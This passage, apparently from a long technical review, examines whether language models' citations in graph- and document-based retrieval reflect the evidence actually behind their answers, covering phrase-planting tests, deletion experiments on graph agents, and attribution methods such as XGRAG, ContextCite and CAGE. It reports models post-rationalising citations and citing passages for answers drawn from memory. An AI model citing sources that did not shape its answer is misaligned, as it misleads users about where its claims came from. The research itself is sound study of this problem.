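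A model also does not necessarily know everything its training data contained. Canedo's questions were about Wikidata entities that almost certainly appeared in training, but the models scored only 0.299 from memory, compared with 0.627 when they had the correct graph and permission to use their own knowledge. The prompts differed between the two conditions, but the models had scored zero without a graph on 48 of the questions.

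Conversely, a model can answer correctly about something it never learned. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked models which of several new drugs treats a given condition, using 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models' training had ended. Without the graph, the models were right about 84% of the time. Drug names follow conventions that can hint at a drug's use. For example, the ending "-penem" indicates a type of antibiotic, which points to an infection. But the name pivekimab sunirine gives no clue that the drug treats a rare blood cancer. The models got that one right in 1 of 12 attempts without the graph, but answered correctly with it.

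A model can therefore answer correctly without the graph by using its memory or the wording of the question. Invented names with no meaningful parts, like those in the fictional graph, rule out both.

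## Do a model's citations name the evidence that shaped its answer?

A model can depend heavily on a graph and still cite the wrong part of it. To test a citation, an experimenter has to change the cited source or add a plausible alternative, then ask the question again. Researchers have mostly done this with passages of text, but Terrenzi and colleagues have done it with a graph.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

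Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would cite a document just because it contains the right words. Their experiment has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and attaches citations to short phrases in its answer.
2. The experimenters copy one cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its prompt.
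4. The experimenters check whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

A page about another subject that ends with the words "Emperor penguin" contains no information about penguins. If a model cites that page for a claim about penguins, it probably chose the citation by matching words. Wallat and colleagues treat such a citation as a sign of post-rationalisation.

They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The result depended on which document received the phrase:

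| Document with the planted phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The highest figure, 57%, counts altered documents in one condition, although the paper's abstract describes it as "up to 57% of the citations". It also covers only the runs in which the new answer repeated the old phrase, 63% to 70% of all runs. Ordinary prompts contain no planted phrases, so the figure doesn't show that 57% of Command R+'s everyday citations are unfaithful. The model can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may sometimes have kept the original citation and added the altered document.

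*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller open model. The model was allowed only one citation per sentence, so it had to drop its original citation to cite the altered passage. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

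This kind of switch happened for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set that uses other web pages. These rates may be lower than Command R+'s because the citation format was stricter or the model was different. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every run, including those where the phrase did not reappear.

They added a control with no planted phrase. If the model had not cited a passage the first time, the control rate is zero, because removing the phrase restores the original prompt. The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time after planting and 100% of the time in the control, so the high rate after planting is not evidence that the phrase caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues looked for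 citations attached to the copied phrase itself, so their 55% does not necessarily have this problem.

Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, although the experiment could only reliably detect changes of about seven percentage points or more. The rewards did not depend on the citations, so they did not encourage faithful citation.

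The planting test gives only indirect evidence about citations that do support the answer, such as the original one to the article about Ledger. If four planted words can move a citation, word matching may have produced the original one too. The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken it from the article and made an error only in the citation. Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more charitable reading: their prompt allowed only answers from the passages, and the altered passage now contained some of the answer's words.

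*How Do LLMs Cite?* offers some evidence that matching words drive citations. The experiment ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contains the answer and once with an irrelevant one. The model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question differs between the runs, because only one of the documents has already mentioned it. Copying that representation from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. The representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Whether the model cites a document therefore seems to depend partly on matching names, in a process that can run alongside the one that produces the answer. These results come from one small model and very simple questions.

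### Asking a model which source mattered most

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked a model directly about its sources. The questions were controversial ones with a yes-or-no answer, such as "Is nuclear power considered renewable?", and each came with about nine documents that argued for different sides. For 200 questions, Llama 3.1 70B had to name the document whose removal would change its decision the most. Naphade then removed each document in turn and found the one with the largest effect:

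$$k = \arg\max_j \left| P(\text{Yes} \mid q, D \setminus \{d_j\}) - P(\text{Yes} \mid q, D) \right|$$

Here $D$ is the full set of documents and $d_j$ is the one removed. The model named the right document for only 26% of the questions. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time, so the model could identify what influenced it to a limited extent.

The measured ranking may be unreliable too. Naphade gives two figures, 0.074 and 0.0074, for how much the full set of documents changed this model's probability of answering "yes". If the smaller figure is right, many individual documents may have had almost no effect, and the top one may have had only slightly more effect than the next. The task also differs from citing, because the most influential document could be evidence against the model's answer, and nobody would expect the model to cite that as support.

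*KG-TRACES* (2025) has a model tag each claim as taken from the knowledge graph or inferred. In a check with the tags hidden, the supplied paths supported 81.0% of the claims that the model had tagged as coming from the graph. The paper takes this as evidence that the tags largely reflect each claim's source, but a model can also recall a fact from memory that one of the paths also contains. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) defines a "Knowledge-Grounded Rate", which distinguishes answers that come fully from the graph, partly from it, or entirely from the model's memory. This helps track which route a system took, but only an intervention can show that the graph's contents determined the answer.

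### Removing the entities that an agent cited

Terrenzi and colleagues ran such interventions on agents that explore a graph. They took 30 questions from 2WikiMultihop and built a graph of 1,815 entities, many linked to passages of text. The agent, which runs on Mistral Small 4, can search for entities, list their neighbours, read the linked text, and then submit an answer with citations. On average it visited 11.9 entities and cited 1.9 of them.

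They also tested two versions with citation rules, which were meant to stop the agent from post-rationalising or citing entities it had never seen:

- visited-only: the software rejects any answer that cites an entity the agent did not visit
- evidence-first: the agent has to submit its evidence and have it validated before it can submit an answer

For each question, Terrenzi and colleagues noted what the agent cited in its first run, changed the graph accordingly, and ran a fresh agent. They left out five questions that the language model had answered correctly with no graph. These are the accuracies on the remaining 25, where one question is worth four percentage points:

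| Graph | Free agent | Evidence-first | Visited-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| Cited entities removed | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| Equal number of random uncited items removed | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| Only cited entities kept | 68% | 28% | 24% |
| All entities kept, but only cited entities' text readable | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 68% | 68% | 60% |

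Cited evidence is necessary if the agent can't reach its answer without it. The free agent originally answered 19 questions correctly. Removing the cited entities made it fail on 13 of these, while removing random entities made it fail on about one. That difference is hard to attribute to chance, even with so few questions. Removing the entities it had visited but not cited, about ten per question, made it fail on only two. The entities the agent cited were therefore the ones that mattered most among those it had seen.

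Cited evidence is sufficient if the agent can reach its answer from that evidence alone. The free agent's citations were nearly sufficient, since its accuracy fell only from 76% to 68%, a difference of two questions, when it had nothing else to use. The agents with citation rules did far worse, at 28% and 24%.

A set of citations is complete if nothing outside it influenced the answer. When the entities it had visited but not cited were removed, each of the three agents answered two or three fewer questions correctly, which suggests that the citations are incomplete. But the effect is small, and the agents share the same questions and language model, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

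Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, define scores that put necessity and sufficiency on a common scale. If $A$ is the accuracy in each condition, then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{cited removed}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{only cited}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

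Trinh and colleagues use these scores for passages that an attribution method ranks highly, but they work equally well for citations. In Terrenzi and colleagues' experiment, $A_{\text{none}}$ is zero because of how they chose the 25 questions. The scores are then:

| Agent | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Evidence-first | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Visited-only | 0.44 | 0.33 |

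By these measures, the rules made the citations much less sufficient and did not clearly make them more necessary. An agent can follow a rule about visits without using what it visited, and an agent that has to submit evidence before answering may already have settled on an answer.

### Why keeping only the cited entities can fail

A reasonable set of citations can look insufficient when the evidence is a graph. Suppose an agent finds JaMarcus Russell's birth state by following (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Mobile) and (Mobile, state, Alabama), and cites the entities Russell and Alabama. If the experimenter keeps only those two entities, both triples disappear because each contains Mobile, and the answer depended on the links in those triples.

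The results when only cited entities had readable text fit this explanation. With the rest of the graph restored, the evidence-first agent recovered from 28% to 60% and the visited-only agent from 24% to 64%. Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on the structure they explore as well as on the text. However, this condition also restored the other entities' metadata, which may have contained some of the needed facts.

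It isn't clear why the free agent did so much better than the others with a tiny graph. It cited only slightly more entities per question (1.9 against 1.8 and 1.6). The citation rules still applied in the second run, so the restricted agents may have had trouble meeting them with so few entities to visit. In that case, their low scores would reflect that difficulty and not poor citations. Giving each agent the entities that another agent cited would help separate these explanations.

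### How far these results can be trusted

The experiment tested one language model on 25 questions, using a graph built for the purpose. The baseline results also appear to mix two sets of questions. The plain language model's 16.7% and the ordinary retrieval system's 56.7% are only possible with 30 questions (5 and 17 correct), while the free agent's 76% is only possible with 25. The agents' scores leave out the five questions that the model could answer unaided, so the table probably understates the agents' lead over ordinary retrieval.

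The random control also has a weakness. Terrenzi and colleagues describe the randomly removed items as text units in one sentence and as entities in the next. If they were text units, the control left all the links in the graph intact and so disrupted it less than removing the cited entities did.

Another problem is that an agent may answer the same question differently on a second run. Random removal barely affected the free agent's accuracy but changed 30.7% of its answers. Terrenzi and colleagues do not report a second run on the unchanged graph, so the removal may not have caused all of those changes. The rise from 76% to 84% after random removal, which they attribute partly to a less noisy graph, could also be ordinary variation.

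Citations also vary between runs. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer again from the same search results, and 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a particular page changed. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), which also tests a search agent by rerunning it, turns off random sampling and uses identical hardware to reduce this variation, but acknowledges that some remains. Any test that compares single runs therefore needs at least one rerun with nothing changed.

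### When either of two triples is enough

Deletion tests also have a logical problem, which more questions and more runs would not solve. Suppose a graph stores Russell's birth state in both directions:

- A: (JaMarcus Russell, birth state, Alabama)
- B: (Alabama, birthplace of, JaMarcus Russell)

A model that doesn't know the answer receives both triples, replies "Alabama", and cites A. There are at least three ways it could have used them. It might read A and turn to B only if A is missing, or do the reverse, or use both and need only one. These are the answers each kind of model would give:

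| Triples supplied | Prefers A | Prefers B | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Alabama | Alabama | Alabama |
| B only | Alabama | Alabama | Alabama |
| A only | Alabama | Alabama | Alabama |
| Neither | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| A changed to Georgia, B unchanged | Georgia | Alabama | Either, or a note that they conflict |

The citation to A is faithful if the model prefers A or uses both, and unfaithful if it prefers B. But the first four rows are the same in all three cases, so no combination of deletions can distinguish them. A tester who deletes only A would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the model had not used it.

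In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions about long documents where the answer appeared in more than one place, such as in a chart and in a sentence repeating its value. Of the initially correct answers, 41% to 56% stayed correct when the researchers covered only the place marked as the source, but became wrong when they covered every known copy. Covering only the marked source would not have shown that these answers depended on the document. Each model had only 25 to 32 initially correct answers, and the researchers deliberately chose inputs with copies, so these percentages don't describe documents in general.

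Exact copies of a fact should be easier to find in a graph than in a document, because a program can search for them. But a graph can also hold a fact indirectly. For example, a model can find Justin Bieber's brother through their father. Six of the free agent's 19 correct answers stayed correct after the entities it cited were removed, and some of those six may have come from indirect routes like this.

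When several sources support the same fact, the model's choice of which to cite can depend on their layout. Selvam and Ghosh took pairs of web pages that supported the same fact and rewrote one page in each pair, either as continuous prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer on average. The answers did not contain more citations overall, and the effect on whether the page was cited at all was inconclusive.

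### Removing every copy, or changing one

One response to the problem is joint removal, which deletes every known copy of a fact at once. In the example, the answer disappears only when both A and B are gone, which shows that the model depends on the fact but not, as Yuan and colleagues point out, which triple it read. Joint removal also works only if the experimenter finds all the copies, and removing more of the graph makes the agent more likely to fail for some other reason. Random controls help with that second problem but don't reveal hidden copies.

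Changing one copy can reveal more than deleting it. In the last row of the table, a model that gives more weight to A answers "Georgia", while one that gives more weight to B still answers "Alabama". This test isn't conclusive either, because a model may process two contradictory triples differently from two that agree.

To test whether an answer came from the sources at all, an experimenter has to change every copy of it in them. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with passages of text in *Cited but Unused*. When an answer contained a date or another number, they replaced that value with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. For six models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers repeated the original value, and so came from memory.

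The models also cited sources when they answered from memory. When the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5 7B wrote that it began in 1037 and cited two passages. The four larger models included a citation in 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as in their answers from the passages. GRACE also swaps facts, though in a graph, and its published scores don't cover citations.

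At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" could still give away the original year, and the test would wrongly count an answer taken from the title as coming from memory. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. An experimenter who swaps a fact in a graph could make the same mistake by leaving the original fact in an entity's description.

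The rate also depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 4.6% when dates were two to five years off and 16.3% when they were more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smaller change gives a better estimate of how often the model relies on memory.

Even a good swap does not fully show how the model reached its original answer. Qwen2.5 7B could state 220 of the tested values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those 220, so passages can override the model's memory when the two disagree. In the original run they agreed, and either could have produced the answer, as with triples A and B.

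To control for memory, Terrenzi and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer unaided. This makes the deletion results easier to interpret, but it doesn't remove memory completely, because a model may fail a two-hop question even when it has memorised one of the two facts. The exclusion also removes the questions on which post-rationalisation is most likely, since the model could answer those from memory. The agents' citations may therefore be less faithful on familiar topics than these experiments suggest.

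### Is a path written under a constraint faithful?

The mask in graph-constrained reasoning (GCR) makes the reasoning path depend on the graph. But Luo and colleagues let the model write its answer freely, so the answer might not depend on the path.

The obvious test is to edit the path before the model gives its final answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes a similar test for ordinary written reasoning, in which the reasoning is cut short or corrupted and the model is asked for the answer again. If the answer changes, it depended on the reasoning. A literature search found no experiment that does this with a path written under a hard constraint, although one may exist.

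Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Suppose GCR writes the path $w$ from Russell through Mobile to Alabama. The experimenter replaces it with $w'$, which goes through Tampa to Florida, and measures how much the probability of the original answer $a$ falls:

$$\Delta = \log P(a \mid q, w) - \log P(a \mid q, w')$$

If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the answer does not depend on which path the model wrote. A second test could replace the path with one that is in the graph but irrelevant, such as the path to Russell's school. This would show whether the model needs a path that supports the answer or just any path.

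GCR's second model, which gives the final answer, needs a separate test. It receives ten paths, each with a provisional answer. Editing one path would leave "Alabama" in that path's provisional answer and perhaps in other paths, so the experimenter would have to change every occurrence.

The second model may also ignore some paths by design. In *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023), a program retrieves paths from the graph and a language model then answers from them. According to the paper, the language model is needed at this stage to identify the important paths, because the retrieved ones can be noisy and irrelevant. A system that shows the user every path it gave the model will therefore probably include some that had no effect on the answer.

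Even if the answer changed with the path, the model's memory could still have influenced which path it wrote. GCR's beam search ranks unfinished paths by the model's token probabilities, and in the worked example "Mobile" had a probability of 0.40. If the graph instead listed a city with a probability of 0.001, that path's score would fall by a factor of 400, and the search might drop it in favour of the path through Russell's school. The school path would still be in the graph, but GCR would have chosen it partly because the model gave the other city a low probability. An experiment could check for this by changing only the city in the graph and recording whether the model still chooses "place of birth".

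## Can the source be identified without relying on the model's own citation?

A researcher can also ignore a model's citations and measure which triples influenced its answer. Attribution methods give each triple, sentence or document a score. Some remove the item and record what changes, and others examine the model's internal calculations. The scores are hard to check because nobody has a list of the triples a model actually used.

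### Removing one triple at a time

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, apply this idea to GraphRAG. Their method has four steps:

1. Retrieve the part of the graph that is relevant to the question, and merge entities that appear under several names.
2. Generate an answer, $a_0$.
3. Remove one component $p$, which is either a triple or an entity with all its triples, and generate a new answer, $a_p$.
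4. Score the component by how much the answer changed.

The score is

$$\text{Imp}(p) = 1 - \text{sim}(a_0, a_p)$$

where sim is the similarity in meaning of the two answers, as measured by a text-embedding model. The program then divides every score by the highest one, so the most important component always gets 1.

Suppose the question is "In which state was JaMarcus Russell born?" and the original answer is "JaMarcus Russell was born in Alabama." The similarities below are made up:

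| Triple removed | New answer | Similarity | Importance | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Mobile) | I don't know. | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| (Mobile, state, Alabama) | JaMarcus Russell was born in Louisiana. | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| (JaMarcus Russell, team, Oakland Raiders) | JaMarcus Russell was born in Alabama. | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The model needed both of the first two triples, but the second gets a low score because the new sentence differs from the original by only one word. XGRAG's prompt may make this worse because it tells the model not to vary its opening sentence. This prevents harmless rewording from looking important, but it also makes answers with different facts nearly identical in all other respects.

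Dividing by the highest score also hides how large the changes were. If the model answers from memory, removing any one triple changes little. But if removing the triple about the Raiders changes "JaMarcus Russell was born in Alabama" to "He was born in Alabama", and the other removals change nothing, the triple about the Raiders gets a score of 1. A user who sees only the final scores can't distinguish this case from one in which a triple determined the answer.

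*KGRAG-Ex* (2025), an earlier system, records only whether the output changed, so it needs no similarity scores. It compared the effects of removing entities, triples and short paths, using medical exam questions from MedMCQA. Removing paths had the greatest effect in 57 of 128 examples, entities in 41, and triples in 30. This order is unsurprising because removing a path takes away several facts at once.

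XGRAG has to generate a new answer for every component it tests. One of its graphs has 21 entities and 15 triples, so removing each of them once requires 36 extra answers. Removing each pair of entities in turn would require another 210. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues limit the computation by using LightRAG, which needs fewer than 100 tokens to retrieve facts for a question, compared with about 610,000 for Microsoft GraphRAG.

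XGRAG removes only one component at a time, so it can miss a fact that the graph stores twice, as can deletion tests of citations. For example, if "Gold Watch", "Watch" and "The Watch" are separate entities, the model can use one when another is missing. Merging duplicate entities helps. On the story of Goldilocks, turning off merging lowered XGRAG's F1 from 0.71 to 0.41.

### XGRAG's reference answers

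Li, Bladinieres and colleagues tested XGRAG on 13 documents from the question-answering datasets NarrativeQA, FairyTaleQA and TriviaQA. Most of the documents are short stories and fairy tales. Small open models with four to eight billion parameters built the graphs and answered the questions. The baseline was RAG-Ex, which removes words or sentences from ordinary retrieved text.

No human labelled the important components. Instead, a component counted as important if its similarity to the model's answer was above 0.5. These are the results:

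| Method | What it removes | F1 | Mean reciprocal rank | Precision in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Ex | Words | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| RAG-Ex | Sentences | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| XGRAG | Entities | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| XGRAG | Triples | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

Reciprocal rank is 1 if the method ranks the most relevant component first, 1/2 if second, and so on. The paper states that XGRAG beats the baseline on every metric, but this is true only when XGRAG removes entities. When it removes triples, its precision in the top 10% is lower than that of sentence-level RAG-Ex.

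The larger problem is that a component can resemble the answer without influencing it. A program that ranked components by similarity to the answer would get a perfect score without changing the graph. In the Russell example, the triple about Mobile could fall below the threshold because it doesn't mention Alabama, even though the model needs it to reach its answer. An irrelevant triple that mentions Alabama could pass.

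The paper's own example, about O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", shows the difference. The question was "What material is the gift Della buys for Jim made out of?", and the system answered "Gold watch". The paper treats this as correct, but Della buys a platinum chain for a gold watch that Jim already owns. Removing Della changed the answer the most, followed by removing the gold watch. The reference would rank the gold watch first because it matches the answer, so XGRAG would score lower for reporting that Della had the larger effect.

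XGRAG's scores also tended to be higher for entities with more links. The paper presents this as evidence that the method captures the graph's structure, but removing a well-connected entity deletes more triples, so it would probably change the answer more anyway. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues acknowledge that relying on similarity may bias their evaluation, and they recommend human labels for future work.

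### Learning from many random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed an influential method for documents that avoids some of these problems. It removes a random half or so of the sentences in the prompt, computes the probability that the model would still write its original answer, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a simple linear model to the results:

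$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stays in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution score, and $b$ is a constant. The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it means the method needs few removals. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

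ContextCite measures changes in token probabilities instead of comparing the meanings of two answers. If removing (Mobile, state, Alabama) makes the model switch from Alabama to Louisiana, the probability of "Alabama" falls sharply, even though the rest of the sentence stays the same. But ContextCite needs those token probabilities, while XGRAG needs only the text of the answers.

Random removals also help when two sentences, A and B, state the same fact. If either one is enough for the model to give its original answer, removing just one has no effect, so a method like XGRAG scores both zero. With random removals, the model always gives that answer when A is present, but only half the time when A is absent. A linear model fitted to these probabilities gives A and B a weight of 0.5 each. (ContextCite uses log-odds, so its numbers would differ.) The weights show that the fact mattered, but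 not which sentence the model used. With three copies, each weight would fall to 0.25.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how much the log probability of the answer fell after they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning, as well as leave-one-out, which removes each sentence in turn.

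### Influence that passes through earlier sentences

Models often write several sentences of reasoning before an answer. A triple may then affect the answer only through an earlier sentence, as in graph-constrained reasoning, where the model writes a path through the graph first. Many attribution methods count only the prompt's direct influence on the final sentence, so they can miss such a triple.

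*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, a method that also counts indirect influence. Unlike a knowledge graph, an attribution graph has the sentences of the prompt and the output as its nodes, and each link has a number for how much one sentence influenced a later one. CAGE takes these numbers from an existing attribution method, replaces negative ones with zero, and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to one.

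For example, suppose a prompt contains the triples $t_1$ = (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Mobile) and $t_2$ = (Mobile, state, Alabama). The model writes "Russell was born in Mobile" and then "His birth state is Alabama". These are the direct influences, again with made-up numbers:

| Sentence | $t_1$ | $t_2$ | First sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell was born in Mobile. | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| His birth state is Alabama. | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

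The total influence of $t_1$ on the final sentence is its direct influence plus the part that passes through the first sentence:

$$0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.46$$

The total for $t_2$ is $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.54$. A method that looked only at direct influence would give $t_1$ one fifth of the score of $t_2$. For longer outputs, CAGE adds up the influence along every route at once. If $A$ is the matrix of direct influences and $I$ is the identity matrix, the matrix of total influences is

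$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The totals for $t_1$ and $t_2$ add up to one, as they always do for a single sentence in CAGE. Even if the model already knew that Russell was born in Alabama, CAGE would divide all the credit among the items in the prompt and give none to the model's memory. CAGE also discards evidence that made the answer less likely, because negative values would make the totals unstable, as Walker and Ewetz explain. They describe CAGE as a simplified picture of influence, not an account of the model's actual computation.

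They combined CAGE with five attribution methods and compared each combination with the original method. In their deletion tests, they blanked out the prompt's sentences one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. On two retrieval tasks, CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on arithmetic problems, by 16%.

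Walker and Ewetz also used the arithmetic problems for a test without deletion. They added the words "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences of each problem, so they knew which sentences contained the information. They counted a real sentence as covered if its score was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons. With a method based on removing sentences, CAGE raised average coverage on Llama 3 8B from 26% to 44%.

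Average coverage was at most 64%, and it fell to 15% with a gradient-based method. Low coverage isn't necessarily a mistake, since some sentences in a problem may matter more than others. A good method should ignore "Unrelated sentence.", but a plausible but useless triple is much harder to ignore.

### What attention can show

A language model's attention weights determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. They are cheap to compute, because the model produces them anyway. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, used them to look for wrong answers. They gave two small models questions about films, each with a graph of about 20 triples, and computed two scores:

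- path reliance: the attention that the answer's tokens pay to the triples on the shortest path from the question to the correct answer, minus the attention they pay to everything else
- semantic alignment: how similar the model's internal representation of each answer token is to that of the closest relevant triple

One might expect more attention to the right path to mean fewer errors, but the relationship was less simple. These are the shares of wrong answers from Llama 2 7B, with each score divided at its median:

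| | Low alignment | High alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Low path reliance | 22.2% | 5.0% |
| High path reliance | 10.9% | 9.5% |

Answers with more attention to the path were wrong less often when alignment was low, but more often when it was high.

Li, Han and colleagues then trained a classifier to detect the wrong answers. Its AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for Llama 2 7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5 7B. But the classifier also used simple features of the text, such as its length and number of commas. With only the two internal scores, the AUC was 0.66 and 0.67. With path reliance alone it was 0.55 and 0.51, so attention contributed very little. The scores also depend on a path to the correct answer, which a system would not have for a new question.

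Even an accurate version of this classifier would not identify an answer's source. Its labels record whether the answer was right, so a correct answer from memory counts as a success.

More generally, a high attention weight on a triple does not establish that the model took its answer from that triple. An attention weight records how much information passes from one token to another in one part of the model, but later calculations can ignore or cancel that information. The model may also attend to a triple for another purpose, such as checking that a name matches.

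Evidence is mixed on whether attention is a good enough guide in practice. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, attention came close to ContextCite with Llama 3 8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which measured the effects of deleting sentences from passages, found attention "uninformative about signed attribution", which includes whether a sentence counts for or against an answer. Attention may be useful for choosing which triples to test, but testing whether a triple affected the answer requires an intervention, such as removing it.

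### Changing the parts of a model that produce citations

The patching experiments in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, which copy internal signals between runs with a relevant and an irrelevant document, also measured how much each component of Llama 3.1 8B contributes to a citation. The outcome is the model's preference for an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. The score for each patch is

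$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{irrelevant}}{\text{relevant} - \text{irrelevant}}$$

where each term is the preference in that run. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the citation, and 0 means that it had no effect.

No single component was responsible for the citation behaviour. Corrupting one important attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) removed more than 60% of it, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The model seems to cite only when several internal conditions hold at once, so citation is easy to disrupt but hard to trigger.

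The experimenters then tried to correct mistakes by strengthening or weakening the important components' signals. Multiplying them by 1.2 produced over 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers. Multiplying them by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but made the answers slightly less accurate.

This is good evidence that the components help cause the citation, but not that they make it faithful. If someone can add a citation while barely changing the answer, the citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from. Stronger signals also produced somewhat more citations to irrelevant documents when the experimenters applied the change to the whole test set.

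The same change worked less well on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents. The share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. To test faithfulness, researchers would also need to find the components that produce the answer and check whether they overlap with those that produce the citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* leaves this to future work.

### Confidence is a separate matter

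Some methods use the language of causes and interventions but don't test the source. *When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Ca2KG, which estimates how likely an answer from a graph is to be right. It asks the model the same question three times without changing the graph. The second prompt tells the model to assume that its answer was wrong because the retrieved facts were poor, and the third tells it to assume that it used the facts badly.

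The model then compares the three answers. The prompt for this step requires the confidence in each answer to be the share of the three that agree with it, so the possible values are one third, two thirds and one. Ca2KG also penalizes answers whose confidence varies between prompts, but this requirement gives an answer the same confidence under all three, so the penalty is always zero if the model follows the instructions.

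This simple vote measured confidence well. On one-hop film questions with GPT-3.5, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.433 to 0.067, and accuracy rose from 55.4% to 87.6%. But a model that remembers an answer can repeat it three times whatever graph is in its prompt, so high confidence is not evidence that it used the triples.

### Testing deletion scores with deletion

ContextCite learns its scores by removing sentences, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate those scores the same way, which is partly circular. They note that leave-one-out is by definition the best possible method on one of their measures, the drop in probability after removing the single highest-scoring sentence. Leave-one-out would score best on that measure even if removing sentences were a poor way to find out what the model used.

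These tests are still informative because the methods could have failed them. ContextCite has to predict the effects of removals it has not seen. CAGE improved both gradient-based and deletion-based methods, which its design did not guarantee. These results are good evidence that the scores predict the effect of deleting part of the prompt, but whether they also identify the source of an answer is a separate question.

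The choice of test can also affect which method looks best. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces a method that came second or third in deletion tests, depending on the model, but did slightly worse when the test added words back. The paper attributes the weaker result to small errors that change the order of the words, and favors a different measure, on which its method does better.

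Abbas and colleagues provide a more independent check. They had already identified which answers came from memory by replacing dates and other numbers in the retrieved passages, so they could test whether attribution scores separated those answers from the rest. An AUROC of 0.5 is again no better than chance:

| What the method compares | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's predictions at the disputed number, with and without the passages | 0.79 (average of six models) |
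| The probability of the whole sentence, with and without the passages | 0.67 (average of six models) |
| The probability of the answer, with each passage removed in turn | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| ContextCite, with 64 random removals | 0.51 (one model) |

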